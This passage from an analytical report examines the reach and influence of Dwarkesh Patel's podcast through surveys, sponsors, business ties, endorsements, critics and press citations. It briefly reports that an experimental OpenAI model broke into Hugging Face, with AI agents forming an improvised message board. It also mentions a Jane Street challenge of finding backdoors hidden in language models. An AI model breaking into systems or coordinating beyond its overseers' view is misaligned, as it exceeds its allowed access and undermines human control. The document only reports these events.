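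The next edition, *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), reported on 1,048 respondents. Of these, 23% were founders or chief technology officers, and about 68% worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people. Senior titles are common among people who build with AI because so many of them work at small companies. If Patel's respondents came from a similar group, which seems likely, many of his 96 chief executives had only a handful of employees.

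### Officials, lab staff and newcomers

A survey asking officials which podcasts they follow would be the natural evidence of the show's audience in government. Good surveys cover what people in Washington read and think, but none seems to have published a figure for Patel's show.

The largest recent survey, by the consultancy Penta Group, covered 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, putting AI level with experts and web searches. An official who asks a chatbot about AI timelines might unknowingly get an argument that a guest first made to Patel, and surveys of listening habits would not capture that.

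Agility PR's *2026 media habits report* (2026) comes closer, because it covers the individual commentators that Washington policy insiders follow. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist and podcast host, ranked first among Democrats, political journalist Jake Sherman among Republicans, and Elon Musk among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Patel is unlikely to have ranked near the top, but the first-place names don't show how many insiders follow lower-ranked commentators. A specialist could also matter a great deal to the few dozen staff who write AI policy while being unknown to everyone else in the sample.

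HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reported that 57% of congressional aides in the Capitol Pulse survey favoured a mix of federal and state rules for AI, with almost no difference between the parties. A similar survey could test the claim about Patel by adding one question about which of ten podcasts the aides had played in the past month. Including an invented podcast in the list would show how many aides tick names they only think they recognise.

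The claim is most plausible for staff at frontier labs, but no one appears to have published a survey of which podcasts they follow. The 45.1% of Patel's respondents who worked in AI presumably included some of them, but Patel asked for respondents' industry, not their employer.

People new to AI safety are easier to find, and there is some evidence about them, though not much. In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 136 people said they had first heard of it on a podcast, and half of them named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. Patel's show was not among the four most often named. The fourth, Ezra Klein's, had about seven mentions, so at most about seven people named Patel's. This is weak evidence about newcomers to AI safety, because the question was about the movement as a whole and many respondents had joined before Patel had much of an audience.

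Nobody named Patel in the informal poll behind *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, but the result depends heavily on the question asked. Abramovitch later explained that only four of the roughly 50 people he asked were AI safety workers he had messaged. He had met the others at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a regular social event called Taco Tuesday. The video maker who had disputed Abramovitch's scores replied that Patel was "quite popular with that crowd". The poll result and this reply could both be right, since people can listen to every episode without thinking of Patel as an AI safety YouTuber.

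### Followers on X

Well-known AI researchers follow Patel on X, but this is much weaker evidence of listening than even the 2024 survey, whose respondents at least described themselves as part of his audience. Following an account takes as little effort as subscribing to a channel, and a researcher may have followed Patel because he interviewed her, because she likes his essays, or because a colleague once shared one of his posts.

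Patel announces episodes and posts clips on X, so his followers will probably see some of them. But a follower who follows 2,000 accounts and looks at the site for ten minutes a day may see the title of an interview every few weeks and never play one. Lists of his famous followers also tend to leave out equally famous researchers who don't follow him, so they can't show what share of the field he reaches. It would be fairer to count how many of the 100 most cited AI researchers follow him and compare that with the number who follow other interviewers, though this would still measure only who might have seen his posts.

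## Backers, sponsors and business ties

Sponsors' spending is better evidence about the podcast's audience than the 2024 survey on some points, because a company loses money if its advertisements don't reach useful listeners, while anyone can tick "CEO" on a survey. Financial ties also give Patel interests of his own and connect him to people whose praise others quote as proof of his influence.

### The early backers

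The first money came from Anil Varanasi, a co-founder of Meter, a San Francisco company that builds computer networks for businesses. Varanasi asked how much Patel needed to keep going for six months. Patel said $10,000, which he thought was high because he was living with his parents and had almost no expenses.

Accounts differ on when Varanasi offered Patel the grant. Benjamin Wallace's April 2026 New York Times profile, as excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!*, places the offer when Patel had "a couple of blog posts and one podcast episode". Patel's 2024 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site places it around his graduation. The show was tiny in either case, and Varanasi was betting on Patel. Varanasi later told Patel, half joking, that he regretted the grant because it had kept Patel from something more ambitious, but he has since changed his mind.

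About a month after Varanasi's grant, Patel got another from Effective Ideas, a programme that supported new bloggers. He called it small and gave no figure. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, later gave him a grant through Emergent Ventures, a programme for promising people with unusual projects. The amount doesn't seem to be public either.

Steve Kuhn, a billionaire former hedge fund manager, offered to invest in the podcast in return for equity. Unlike a grant, such a deal would give the funder part ownership of the business and a gain if it grew. It is unclear whether Patel accepted. His 2024 history of the show doesn't mention Kuhn, but it also leaves out the Emergent Ventures grant, so Kuhn's absence is weak evidence that Patel declined.

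Most of these people knew one another. Caplan had taught Varanasi, he introduced Patel to Cowen, and he was staying at Kuhn's house in Austin in the summer of 2020. These ties don't mean that he arranged the money, and Caplan writes that he remembered nothing about Varanasi's part. The early grants show only that a few well-connected people thought Patel was talented, because they came too soon to be evidence of the show's influence.

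### Advertising, subscriptions and a book

By mid-2024 Patel described advertising as "quite lucrative". He said he turned down most potential sponsors and accepted only companies he thought were great. He spent a day or more on each advertisement, negotiating a price, writing and recording a script, often re-recording it after the sponsor had commented, and working with his editor on the graphics.

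He wondered whether to spend the time on articles for paying subscribers instead. He expected subscriptions to earn less at first, but thought they would protect him if he lost his advertising income. The number of paying subscribers would be a better measure than advertising of how much listeners value the show, because subscribers spend their own money on it.

Patel wrote *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI based on his interviews, with Gavin Leech. Stripe Press published it in 2025, according to *Between Hype and History*, a review in American Affairs. Stripe Press belongs to the payments company Stripe, which has also sponsored the podcast, and Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, has been a guest. Stripe makes its money from payments, so unlike an ordinary publisher, it can publish a book because its founders like the ideas in it, even if they don't expect it to sell. The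 book is therefore better evidence that Patel has admirers at Stripe than that he has a large market.

### How sponsorship works now

In August 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's sponsor page offered quarterly partnerships. Each included an advertisement in the middle of about nine episodes, a mention in the newsletter sent with each of those episodes, and an in-person event that Patel would work on with the sponsor. He would not take another sponsor from the same product category during the partnership. The page gave no price.

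Nine episodes a quarter with three sponsors each require 27 advertisements, which would take Patel at least 27 working days at the rate he described in 2024. Quarterly deals presumably save him some negotiating, but he still writes new copy for each episode.

Jane Street, a trading firm, sponsored all eight interviews that Patel released between 13 March and 22 May 2026, according to his show notes. Labelbox and Mercury sponsored the first three, through 7 April. Cursor sponsored the remaining five, from 15 April, while Crusoe sponsored three of those and Google one. Since Crusoe did not sponsor all five, either the terms were looser that spring or some sponsors bought less than a full quarter.

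The table adds sponsors from four episodes in August and September: *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) and *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026).

| Sponsor | What it does or was advertising | Months in 2026 | What it wanted from listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | Trading firm | March to May, September | Job applications from engineers and interns |
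| Labelbox | Data and tests for AI models | March, April | AI developers as customers |
| Mercury | Banking for startups | March, April | Business customers |
| Crusoe | Cloud computing for AI | April, May | Companies that rent AI chips |
| Cursor | AI coding tool | April, May | Users |
| Google | Gemma 4, a model that runs on a laptop | April | Users |
| xAI | Grok Bot, an AI agent | August, September | Users |
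| Antithesis | Automated software testing | September | Software teams as customers |

Earlier sponsors included Stripe and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. Apart from Jane Street, which mostly wants to hire listeners, nearly all of these companies sell things that engineers or startup founders use at work.

### What the spending shows

Jane Street is the most informative case because it kept paying. Its advertisements ran in March, in April and May, and again in September, which would be three different quarters under the current terms. They send listeners to a web address ending in Patel's first name, so the firm can count visits and probably trace some job applications to the show. It would be unlikely to keep renewing if it could see that it was getting nothing.

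It might not need many good applicants, though. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sponsor pays $250,000 a quarter, and that each extra engineer it hires is worth $500,000 more to the firm than they cost. The number of extra hires it needs per quarter is then:

Price of the sponsorship / net value of one hire = 250,000 / 500,000 = 0.5

Jane Street's sponsorship would break even if it brought in two extra hires a year from an audience of several hundred thousand. The firm's renewals are therefore good evidence that the show reaches some very good engineers, but they don't show what share of listeners are engineers. A company like Mercury earns much less from each new customer, so it presumably needs far more of them.

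Jane Street has also tested listeners' skills. It hid backdoors, secret triggers that make a model behave differently, in three language models and challenged Patel's audience to find them. Creating the backdoors took about 20,000 hours of computing on AI chips, and the computing alone would have cost about $40,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. According to Patel, some people sent in clever solutions but nobody solved all three. A listener had earlier solved a puzzle about an image-recognition network and posted an explanation on X. Working solutions are better evidence of technical skill than a survey, in which respondents can exaggerate their jobs, but without the number of entries they don't show how common such listeners are.

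A heading on the sponsor page makes the larger claim that the audience "Influences billions of dollars in annual tech spend". In the 2024 survey behind it, about 80 respondents controlled between $1 million and $10 million a year and 40 controlled more, so the survey supports a total of at least $480 million. The total could have been in the billions if a few respondents had very large budgets, but those budgets would have covered much more than technology.

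This spending doesn't show whether officials listen to the podcast. A company trying to reach them would probably advertise differently. A defence contractor might promote a weapons system, for example, or a trade association might argue against a bill. None of the advertisements in the table is like that. Officials may still listen, because the lack of such advertisements could simply mean that a company that needs to persuade twenty officials would do better to hire a lobbyist than to sponsor a podcast.

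The spending is also poor evidence about beliefs. Jane Street, Cursor and Crusoe all sponsored the interview with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and, three weeks later, one with the geneticist David Reich about ancient DNA. They were paying to reach Patel's listeners, whatever the subject, and a listener can open an account with Mercury without believing that AGI is near.

Jane Street has an interest in AI timelines. In September Patel advertised a debate that the firm was holding in San Francisco the next month, on whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in ability as AI improves itself. The panel included Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who continued the argument on Patel's show in November. Jane Street held its first debate on the question in 2011, nine years before the podcast existed, so the podcast did not prompt the firm's initial interest.

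### Sponsors, guests and MatX

Some sponsors' executives have been guests, including Collison, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. Musk's interview came out in February 2026, and xAI was advertising by 25 August. The six-month gap makes it unlikely that the advertising bought the interview, but Patel now has a reason to stay on good terms with Musk.

Guests with something to promote may be a bigger problem than sponsors, because a chief executive can promote a company for two hours without buying an advertisement. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Huang and Musk were each "doubtless talking his agenda and book", meaning that they argued for whatever would help their companies.

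Patel also uses sponsors' products to make the show, and in many of the advertisements he describes how he has used them. He said that he does most of his work in Cursor, and that his team uses Grok Bot to suggest edits to rough cuts and pick out possible clips, which he then reviews. A sponsor's employee has also helped him prepare for an episode. Before an interview about how companies train and run language models, he talked to a Jane Street engineer about computing hardware, and called the conversation "extremely helpful" preparation. The help was technical and probably made the interview better.

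The guest in that episode, on 29 April, was Reiner Pope, the chief executive of the chip startup MatX. Patel is an angel investor in MatX, meaning that he put his own money into the young company in return for a share of it. He disclosed this in the notes to both that episode and a second one with Pope on 22 May, writing "full disclosure - I'm an angel investor". He didn't say there how large his stake is. In both episodes Pope lectured at a blackboard about how AI hardware works. The lectures could help MatX even if they didn't mention its products, because engineers impressed by them might want to work for Pope or buy his chips.

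Patel spent part of his interview with Huang on whether rival chips would break Nvidia's hold on the market. The episode notes don't mention his stake in MatX, which hopes to compete with Nvidia. The investment probably made no difference to his questions, since any good interviewer would have asked Huang about competitors, but the same one-sentence disclosure would have let listeners judge that for themselves.

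### Anthropic and Aschenbrenner's fund

Wallace's profile also reported connections between Patel, staff at Anthropic and the investment fund of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Many of these connections are also public elsewhere, often because Patel mentioned them himself.

In a 2025 episode, Patel introduced Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both then at Anthropic, as "my friends". Douglas is also a friend and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, according to a Fortune article (Goldman, 2025). In September 2026, Patel used the word "friends" for three researchers at Thinking Machines, Zyphra and Baseten.

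In his June 2024 interview, Aschenbrenner said he found the show when its best episode had a couple of hundred views. Patel replied that Aschenbrenner, Douglas and Bricken had taught him much of what he knew about AI, and that Aschenbrenner was "probably most significant" of the three. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner and Patel also shared an office, and Aschenbrenner hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

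The 2024 interview came out on the day Aschenbrenner began publishing *Situational Awareness*, his long essay on the coming of AGI. It also helped to publicise his hedge fund of the same name. Goldman describes the episode as "tied to the launch", and quotes Aschenbrenner telling Patel that investors could perhaps make a hundred times their money if markets suddenly recognised that AGI was coming. Listeners could tell that he had a commercial interest, because Patel's announcement, reproduced in For Our Posterity's *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, listed "starting an AGI investment firm" among the topics.

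The fund's first backers don't seem to have found Aschenbrenner through the podcast. They included the brothers Patrick and John Collison and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. According to Goldman, Patrick Collison reportedly met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got in touch after reading one of Aschenbrenner's blog posts in 2023. Graham Duncan, a hedge fund investor who put in his own money, told Goldman he found Aschenbrenner's paper provocative. The episode may have brought in later investors, but nobody has shown that it did.

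The fund has since become large enough for its connections to matter. Roytburg reports that it managed more than $1.5 billion in October 2025 and reached $45 billion before falling chip stocks nearly ruined it in July 2026, leaving about $10 billion. It kept a stake in Anthropic through the crisis, after a plan to sell $3.5 billion of it failed. Aschenbrenner was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei has also been Patel's guest. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund used its November letter to investors to back Anthropic and predict that Nvidia would lose its advantage over competitors.

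Patel therefore has friends who gain if people expect advanced AI soon and think well of Anthropic. He may not share their investments, though, and working in the same office as Aschenbrenner doesn't mean he has money in the fund. If he does, that conflict of interest is much more serious than the one over MatX, because the fund's returns depend on AI, the subject of many of his interviews. Patel could settle this by listing his investments on the show's website.

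### Does closeness count for or against him?

Other hosts and writers tend to treat Patel's closeness to the industry as a qualification. *Are we vastly underestimating AI?*, a podcast from the investment company Fundrise, introduces him by citing his "close friendships" with the next generation of leaders inside AI companies. Pompliano (2026) summarises the New York Times profile in *The podcaster letting you eavesdrop on the AI elite*, saying that Patel's proximity "gives him real influence" over how the industry talks about its future.

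Researchers probably say more to someone they trust who understands their work, which gives other researchers a reason to listen. Patel thought his interview with Douglas and Bricken went viral in 2024 partly because the three of them were friends and talked as they would at dinner.

Patel's closeness to Aschenbrenner, Douglas and Bricken doesn't show that the podcast influenced them. He learned about AI from them, so much of the influence seems to have gone the other way. If Douglas agrees with what he hears on the show, he may be hearing his own opinions repeated. If Patel changes a friend's mind over lunch at the office, that also isn't evidence of the podcast's influence.

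Closeness also makes praise from the industry harder to count. Ten researchers who all admire the show look like ten pieces of evidence, but if they go to the same parties, they may have picked up the opinion from one another. Statisticians have a formula for samples in which people resemble each other:

Effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their opinions, from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete agreement. With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, the ten endorsements would count as about 1.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about five. Nobody has measured the correlation among Patel's admirers, but it is surely above zero for people who have lived together or shared an office.

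Despite these ties, Patel can evidently disagree with his friends in public. Aschenbrenner used the 2024 interview to argue that AGI could arrive by 2027. Patel disagreed in a June 2025 essay, which was awkward for someone close to a fund that was betting on AGI. His friends' praise is still weaker evidence than praise from an engineer at a rival company who has never met him.

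## Praise, press profiles and the show's own claims

Patel's friends praise the show, and since 2024 writers at four well-known publications have also judged it important. These writers offered different evidence and didn't all have the same audience in mind.

Marantz (2024) wrote in The New Yorker that Patel's podcast is to "the doomer crowd" what The Joe Rogan Experience is to "jujitsu bros". The March 2024 article, *Among the AI Doomsayers*, is about people in the Bay Area who fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Marantz gives no audience figure and names no listener to support the comparison, so it rests on his own impression of the community.

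That September, TIME put Patel on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Pillay (2024), writing in TIME, called the show "vital listening for those working on the technology". Pillay supported this with praise from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and from Zuckerberg. Neither man builds AI models himself, and Pillay quoted no engineer or researcher who listens.

The Economist, which had already used the phrase "the ear of Silicon Valley", called Patel "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster" in April 2025. Both times it named guests but no listeners. Benjamin Wallace's New York Times profile of April 2026 gives more details that a reader can check, including Patel's connections to staff at Anthropic and to Aschenbrenner's fund, but these connections don't show that the people he knows listen to the podcast.

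Marantz's verdict is about doomers, Pillay's is about AI workers, and The Economist's is about Silicon Valley. These groups overlap, but many engineers at AI companies aren't doomers, and many investors in Silicon Valley have never built a model. The three verdicts therefore support one another less than they seem to, and none of them covers people in government.

A claim about the show's reach isn't necessarily better supported because it comes with audience figures. Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, a friendly review of his book, said the channel had 1 million YouTube subscribers and added that "millions are tuning in, from frontier researchers to schoolchildren". Millions of people have certainly seen clips from the show, but many of those viewers were watching Sarah Paine's talks about Mao.

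### Seven endorsements

The sponsor page on the Dwarkesh Podcast site lists seven undated endorsements. A July 2024 copy of the site has five of them, so Patel must have added those from Nadella and John Schulman later.

| Endorser | Words on the sponsor page | Guest? | Financial tie to Patel | Earliest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | "Big fan of your podcast" | Yes | None known | July 2024 list |
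| Satya Nadella | "I'm a big listener" | Yes | None known | After July 2024 |
| Jeff Bezos | "You're thoughtful and thought-provoking" | Not as far as is known | None known | Twitter, about 2022 |
| Patrick Collison | "I'm a big fan of Dwarkesh's podcast" | Yes | Stripe sponsored the show and published the book | July 2024 list |
| Nat Friedman | "at least two sigma above SF mean" | Yes | None known | July 2024 list |
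| Tyler Cowen | "one of the very best interviewers around" | Yes | Gave him a grant | July 2024 list |
| John Schulman | "I'm a big fan" | Yes | None known | After July 2024 |

Six of the seven have been guests, and Bezos was praising a blog post. In his 2024 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel recalled that the post "got Jeff Bezos to say nice things about me", a few months after his first grant. Mercury listed Bezos among people who had "praised [Patel's] interviews", but the compliment is good evidence only that he read one essay, not that he has ever heard an interview.

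The original context of the other six is harder to find. Zuckerberg's use of "your" suggests he was addressing Patel, perhaps around the time of their April 2024 interview, when a compliment would have been ordinary politeness.

People with ties to Patel can still praise him sincerely. Collison may have agreed to an interview, and Stripe may have bought advertisements, because he already liked the show. Cowen's praise is harder to separate from his interests, since he funded Patel early and looks better if Patel succeeds. Patel also admires Cowen, writing in the 2024 update that Cowen "hosts the best interview podcast out there".

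In his full remark, Friedman joked that Patel's "milieu" is two sigma, or standard deviations, above the San Francisco average and four above the average for podcasts. On a bell curve, about one in 32,000 is at least four sigma above average, which would put Patel among the best 160 or so of the world's five million podcasts. But "milieu" means the people around Patel, so Friedman may have been complimenting Patel's friends as much as the show.

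Only Nadella says he listens regularly. "Big fan" could mean that Schulman plays every episode or that he has enjoyed a couple of them. Nadella accepted Patel's emailed invitation within four minutes, which gives his claim a little support, because people seldom agree that fast to appear on a podcast they have never heard of. By then, though, a list of past guests might have been enough to persuade him. He may also split his listening among several shows, since the Latent Space team has heard that he listens to their podcast too.

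The page also quotes two advertisers. James Evans, the chief executive of the software company CommandBar, wrote that Patel "delivers probably the highest signal to noise in AI and tech generally". Evans was announcing CommandBar's sponsorship, so he had an incentive to make it sound like a good decision. Alberto Rizzoli of V7 Labs called Patel "picky on endorsements and a pleasure to work with", which is praise for a business partner and not evidence about the audience.

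Patel chose all of these quotations. Nobody publishes a matching list of prominent people who tried the show and gave up after twenty minutes.

### One phrase in many places

Other podcasts have introduced Patel in both admiring and neutral terms. Every (2024) called him "the star podcaster". The notes to *The Tech Behind Signalgate*, a March 2025 episode of The New York Times' podcast Hard Fork, called him a "tech podcaster". Core Memory's *Dwarkesh Patel Wants People to Learn Things*, from around the time his book came out, called him "a stellar interviewer".

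In May 2026 the British interview show TRIGGERnometry opened its profile of Patel with "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster". The phrase came from The Economist's blurb for one podcast episode. The profile put it in quotation marks but didn't name The Economist. "It's a hell of a title," the profile went on, "currently held by Dwarkesh Patel." It also cited TIME's list, which it dated a year late, and included the headline of Mercury's 2024 profile.

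TRIGGERnometry's praise for Patel adds little to that from The Economist, TIME and Mercury, so counting all four as separate judgements would overstate the evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a well-informed writer is three times as likely to call Patel Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster if he is than if he isn't. One such judgement multiplies the odds that he is the favourite by 3, and three independent judgements multiply them by 27 (3 × 3 × 3). If the second and third writers copied the first, all three together multiply the odds by only 3, because the copiers would have written the same words whether or not he was the favourite.

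Retelling can also change a claim. American Kahani's *The Rise and Rise of Dwarkesh Patel*, an undated profile that lists Mercury among its sources, calls Patel "Silicon Valley's favorite interviewer". The profile may have taken that idea from The Economist, or it may have appeared first. It also repeats Mercury's statement that an interview with Dario Amodei is in the congressional record. Mercury named the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as one of Patel's guests, but American Kahani names him as a listener, which may well be true but is not what Mercury wrote.

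Mercury isn't a disinterested source either. It sponsored the show in 2026, two years after publishing its profile, and Patel has written for its blog about how he prepares for interviews.

Writers use similar language about other shows. In a list of the best technology and business podcasts of 2024, The Information called 20VC "a new Silicon Valley must-listen", partly because its host, the venture capitalist Harry Stebbings, "lands great guests". The Economist reasoned the same way about Patel, from his guests to his listeners. Many shows can be must-listens at once, so the label doesn't place Patel above Stebbings.

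"Deeply researched" is another recurring phrase, and it has better support than the claim that Patel is Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster, which no poll has tested. The July 2024 list of endorsements included one from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, "Deeply researched interviews with obscure intellectuals". The first three words are also the show's tagline, and Pillay called the show "one of the most deeply-researched podcasts" on AI. Some writers may have copied the phrase, but Patel does prepare at length, so several could have arrived at it on their own.

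### How Patel describes the show

On the sponsor page, Patel claims the "smartest and most valuable audience" only among shows as big as his, so a smaller podcast could have a better one. He also calls the show a "trusted voice" for top leaders, though none of the survey figures below that claim measures trust. He wrote these claims to sell advertisements, so they are a poor guide to how much influence he thinks he has.

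Patel's book, *The Scaling Era*, is subtitled an oral history, and Stripe Press describes it as "the first comprehensive and contemporary portrait" of AI. As Sophia Brown-Heidenreich pointed out in her American Affairs review, oral historians have usually recorded people whom official archives left out, such as steelworkers and coal miners. Patel instead recorded the people in charge. "Comprehensive" is much harder to defend than "oral history", a fairly modest label for a record of what participants thought at the time, whether or not they were right.

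Patel often plays down his job. "I was 2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years," he wrote in the 2024 update. He was planning a startup that would build on somebody else's AI model, and kept telling himself he would quit after the next exciting interview. His parents thought the podcast was a distraction. When Bezos praised him, they asked whether he could talk to Bezos about a job at Amazon. In November 2026, when a reader asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day, Patel answered that it was debatable whether he had a real job.

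He was less modest when he told Mercury that some popular podcasters don't seem to be trying, and that meeting experts had made him realise "you're a part of the clique that's supposed to do the thinking".

His plans to quit show that even he didn't expect much from the podcast in 2022 and 2023, but they aren't evidence about its influence after the audience grew. The joke about his job isn't evidence either, since a host who knew that senior officials listened could make the same joke.

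### Critics and replies

Mercury reported in 2024 that people were starting to call Patel "the new Lex Fridman". The comparison also worked against him. Pillay wrote in TIME that some people had criticised "podcasts like Patel's" for being too friendly to technology leaders and letting them ramble, and linked to a March 2024 Bloomberg newsletter about Fridman. Pillay responded that Patel aims to make "the highest quality intellectual content out there", which doesn't address the criticism.

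Brown-Heidenreich, who admires Patel, confirmed part of it. She wrote that he "rarely touches on hot-button issues", even with founders who are in the news, and that this makes guests trust him enough to think aloud.

Kyle Paoletta sees the same habit as a failing. In *Autonomous agents* (Columbia Journalism Review, December 2026), he wrote about what happened after an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Politicians of both parties called for investigations and legal action, while Patel recorded a monologue on the technical details, comparing the AI agents' improvised message board to the army that Philip II of Macedon assembled for his son Alexander.

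Paoletta groups Patel's show with All-In, TBPN and The a16z Show as podcasts that AI insiders make for one another. That is a little unfair, because neither an AI company nor an AI investor owns Patel's show, though it has carried advertisements from Google and xAI. OpenAI bought TBPN in 2026 for more than $100 million, and a venture capital firm with billions of dollars in AI startups produces The a16z Show.

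Patel's defenders can point to his interview with Jensen Huang, which shows that he can press a powerful guest hard on policy. Pirate Wires (2026) counted about 40 minutes of argument over selling chips to China, and Kantrowitz (2026), in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, thought Huang "stumbled" and lost his usual calm. But Patel had already argued for export controls in his own writing, and Huang isn't a close friend. Pressing his friends at Anthropic for 40 minutes on something he thought they had got wrong would be a harder test.

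Brown-Heidenreich mainly criticises *The Scaling Era* for recording "a community talking to itself". The book leaves out Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who considers large language models a dead end, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the idea that bigger models will keep getting better. Its main dissenter is François Chollet, who created a well-known test of machine reasoning. The interviewees who gave a date for AGI chose years from 2025 to 2040. Patel has since interviewed Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton, who are more cautious, but Brown-Heidenreich doubts that they count as sceptics. She thinks they question whether AI will transform everything within years but still expect it to be at least a trillion-dollar industry.

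This criticism matters most to the claim of influence. If most listeners already expect AGI fairly soon, the show has less to change, and their praise may partly be agreement. But "fairly soon" could mean anything from 2025 to 2040, and a listener who moved from one end of that range to the other might change careers as a result.

Brown-Heidenreich also found little in the book for policymakers. It doesn't discuss export controls, or whether federal law should override state laws on AI. A reader in government would have to look for Patel's views on these issues in his essays and scattered interviews.

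A weaker criticism, made in an AI Policy Bulletin review, is that the book doesn't define its terms. A Goodreads reply, apparently by Patel's co-author Gavin Leech, gives a count of 140 definitions, and Brown-Heidenreich also found the terms explained as they came up.

Patel's stake in MatX and Google's sponsorship are financial conflicts of interest, so she was too generous when she wrote that he is free of them because he has never worked for an AI lab. TRIGGERnometry made a similar mistake when it contrasted him with people who profit if others believe in AI.

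Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) criticizes ideas that many of Patel's guests discuss. Farrell (2025) reviewed it for Lawfare in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Becker begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who has been on Patel's show, and his hopes for perfect health and immortality. Becker regards such futures as fantasies that serve Silicon Valley's wish to control humanity's future. If he is right, the popularity of a podcast about superintelligence in Silicon Valley may show only that its listeners share a faith in such futures.

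Patel could reply that he is one of the doubters. He told TRIGGERnometry that people in Silicon Valley see him as a sceptic because they expect the singularity immediately, while he thought it would take five to ten years. That would probably not impress Becker. AI's progress since the book came out is a better reply. In November 2026 Patel pointed out that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, though it still "can't be my video editor". Such results make it much harder to dismiss very capable AI as a fantasy, but they don't bring immortality or space empires much closer.

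### Listeners who say what they got from it

Brown-Heidenreich's review contains a more useful testimonial than most on the sponsor page. She wrote that "many, myself included," had come to look to Patel's conversations for how to think about AI. She works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, so at least one person who writes about AI policy follows the show closely. She didn't name an opinion the show had changed. She also described the American political elite as "largely oblivious to what is actually happening" in AI. If large numbers of officials had been listening to Patel, someone in her position would probably have noticed.

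The clearest account of the show's effect concerns the historian Sarah Paine. Patel told Mercury that after her first interview, the president of the Naval War College called it the biggest media event in the college's history. The economics blogger Noah Smith then interviewed Paine because he had liked the episode. This is Patel's version, but it is easy to believe because Paine was little known.

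In August 2025 Patel ran a fundraiser for charities that oppose factory farming and offered to match up to $250,000 in donations. He and his listeners, including Smith and Patrick Collison, raised more than $2 million. Donations are better evidence of influence than compliments because they cost money, though some of the donors might have given to similar charities anyway.

Nadella, Brown-Heidenreich and Smith are therefore credible examples of prominent or well-placed people who pay attention to the show. We can't infer from their testimony how many others do, and none of the three has said that an episode made them expect AGI sooner or worry more about China.

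## Citations by journalists, investors and AI researchers

Citations are more independent than the endorsements Patel chose for his sponsor page, because he doesn't control who cites his episodes. They are also easier to check than praise, because the citing document shows what the writer took from the show.

A citation trace is a search for these documents. The searcher picks an episode and looks for its title, the names of the host and guest, and a few distinctive phrases, since writers often quote a guest without naming the show. The searcher then reads each result to see what the writer did with the episode. Four grades cover most cases:

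1. A mention: the writer names, links to or quotes the episode without building anything on it.
2. News: a reporter treats the guest's words as an event worth reporting.
3. Evidence: a writer uses the episode to support or attack a claim.
4. Credit: someone writes that the episode changed their view, or a decision they made.

Citations that mention the podcast, report news from it or use it as evidence reach only the citation step on the five-step scale. A citation that credits the podcast with influencing someone can show a change of belief or action, but only if that person is right about what changed their mind.

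In a typical mention, Jason Kottke's blog post *What Robert Caro Has Learned About Power* (2026) linked to Patel's interview with Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson, and quoted an exchange about getting people to reveal things they shouldn't. Kottke added that Caro is 91, so "every interview with him is a precious jewel". He clearly thought the interview was worth his readers' time, but he didn't draw any conclusion from it.

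A wire story about an interview should count as one citation, even if dozens of sites reprint it. The reprints reach more readers, but only one news desk decided that the interview was worth covering.

The examples below come from news sites, newsletters and blogs on the open web, and most concern the interview with Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The search did not cover fund letters, bank research, earnings calls, academic papers, or press coverage of the Karpathy and Sutskever interviews. These are large gaps, and the lack of examples from those sources is not evidence that people there ignore the show.

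### What reporters took from the Huang interview

Patel released the interview with Nvidia's Huang on Wednesday 15 April 2026. Bloomberg covered it within about a day, and the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried the report on 16 April as *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026). Mythos is an AI model so good at finding weaknesses in software that its developer, Anthropic, had released it only to selected companies and officials. Huang argued that American and Chinese researchers should agree on what not to use such AI for. Bloomberg's reporter mentioned the "technology-focused Dwarkesh Podcast" once and didn't name Patel.

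Other outlets focused more on the argument between Huang and Patel. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang ‘nearly lost his composure’* led with Huang's reply when Patel suggested that Nvidia might lose the Chinese market anyway: "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser." The site named Patel, explained that he was playing devil's advocate, and embedded a three-minute clip and the full video.

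*Lunacy*, from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, presented Huang's exchange with Patel as an attack on Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In January, Amodei had compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Patel raised the comparison, and Huang called it "lunacy". Someone who read only the headline and summary could think that the two chief executives had been arguing directly.

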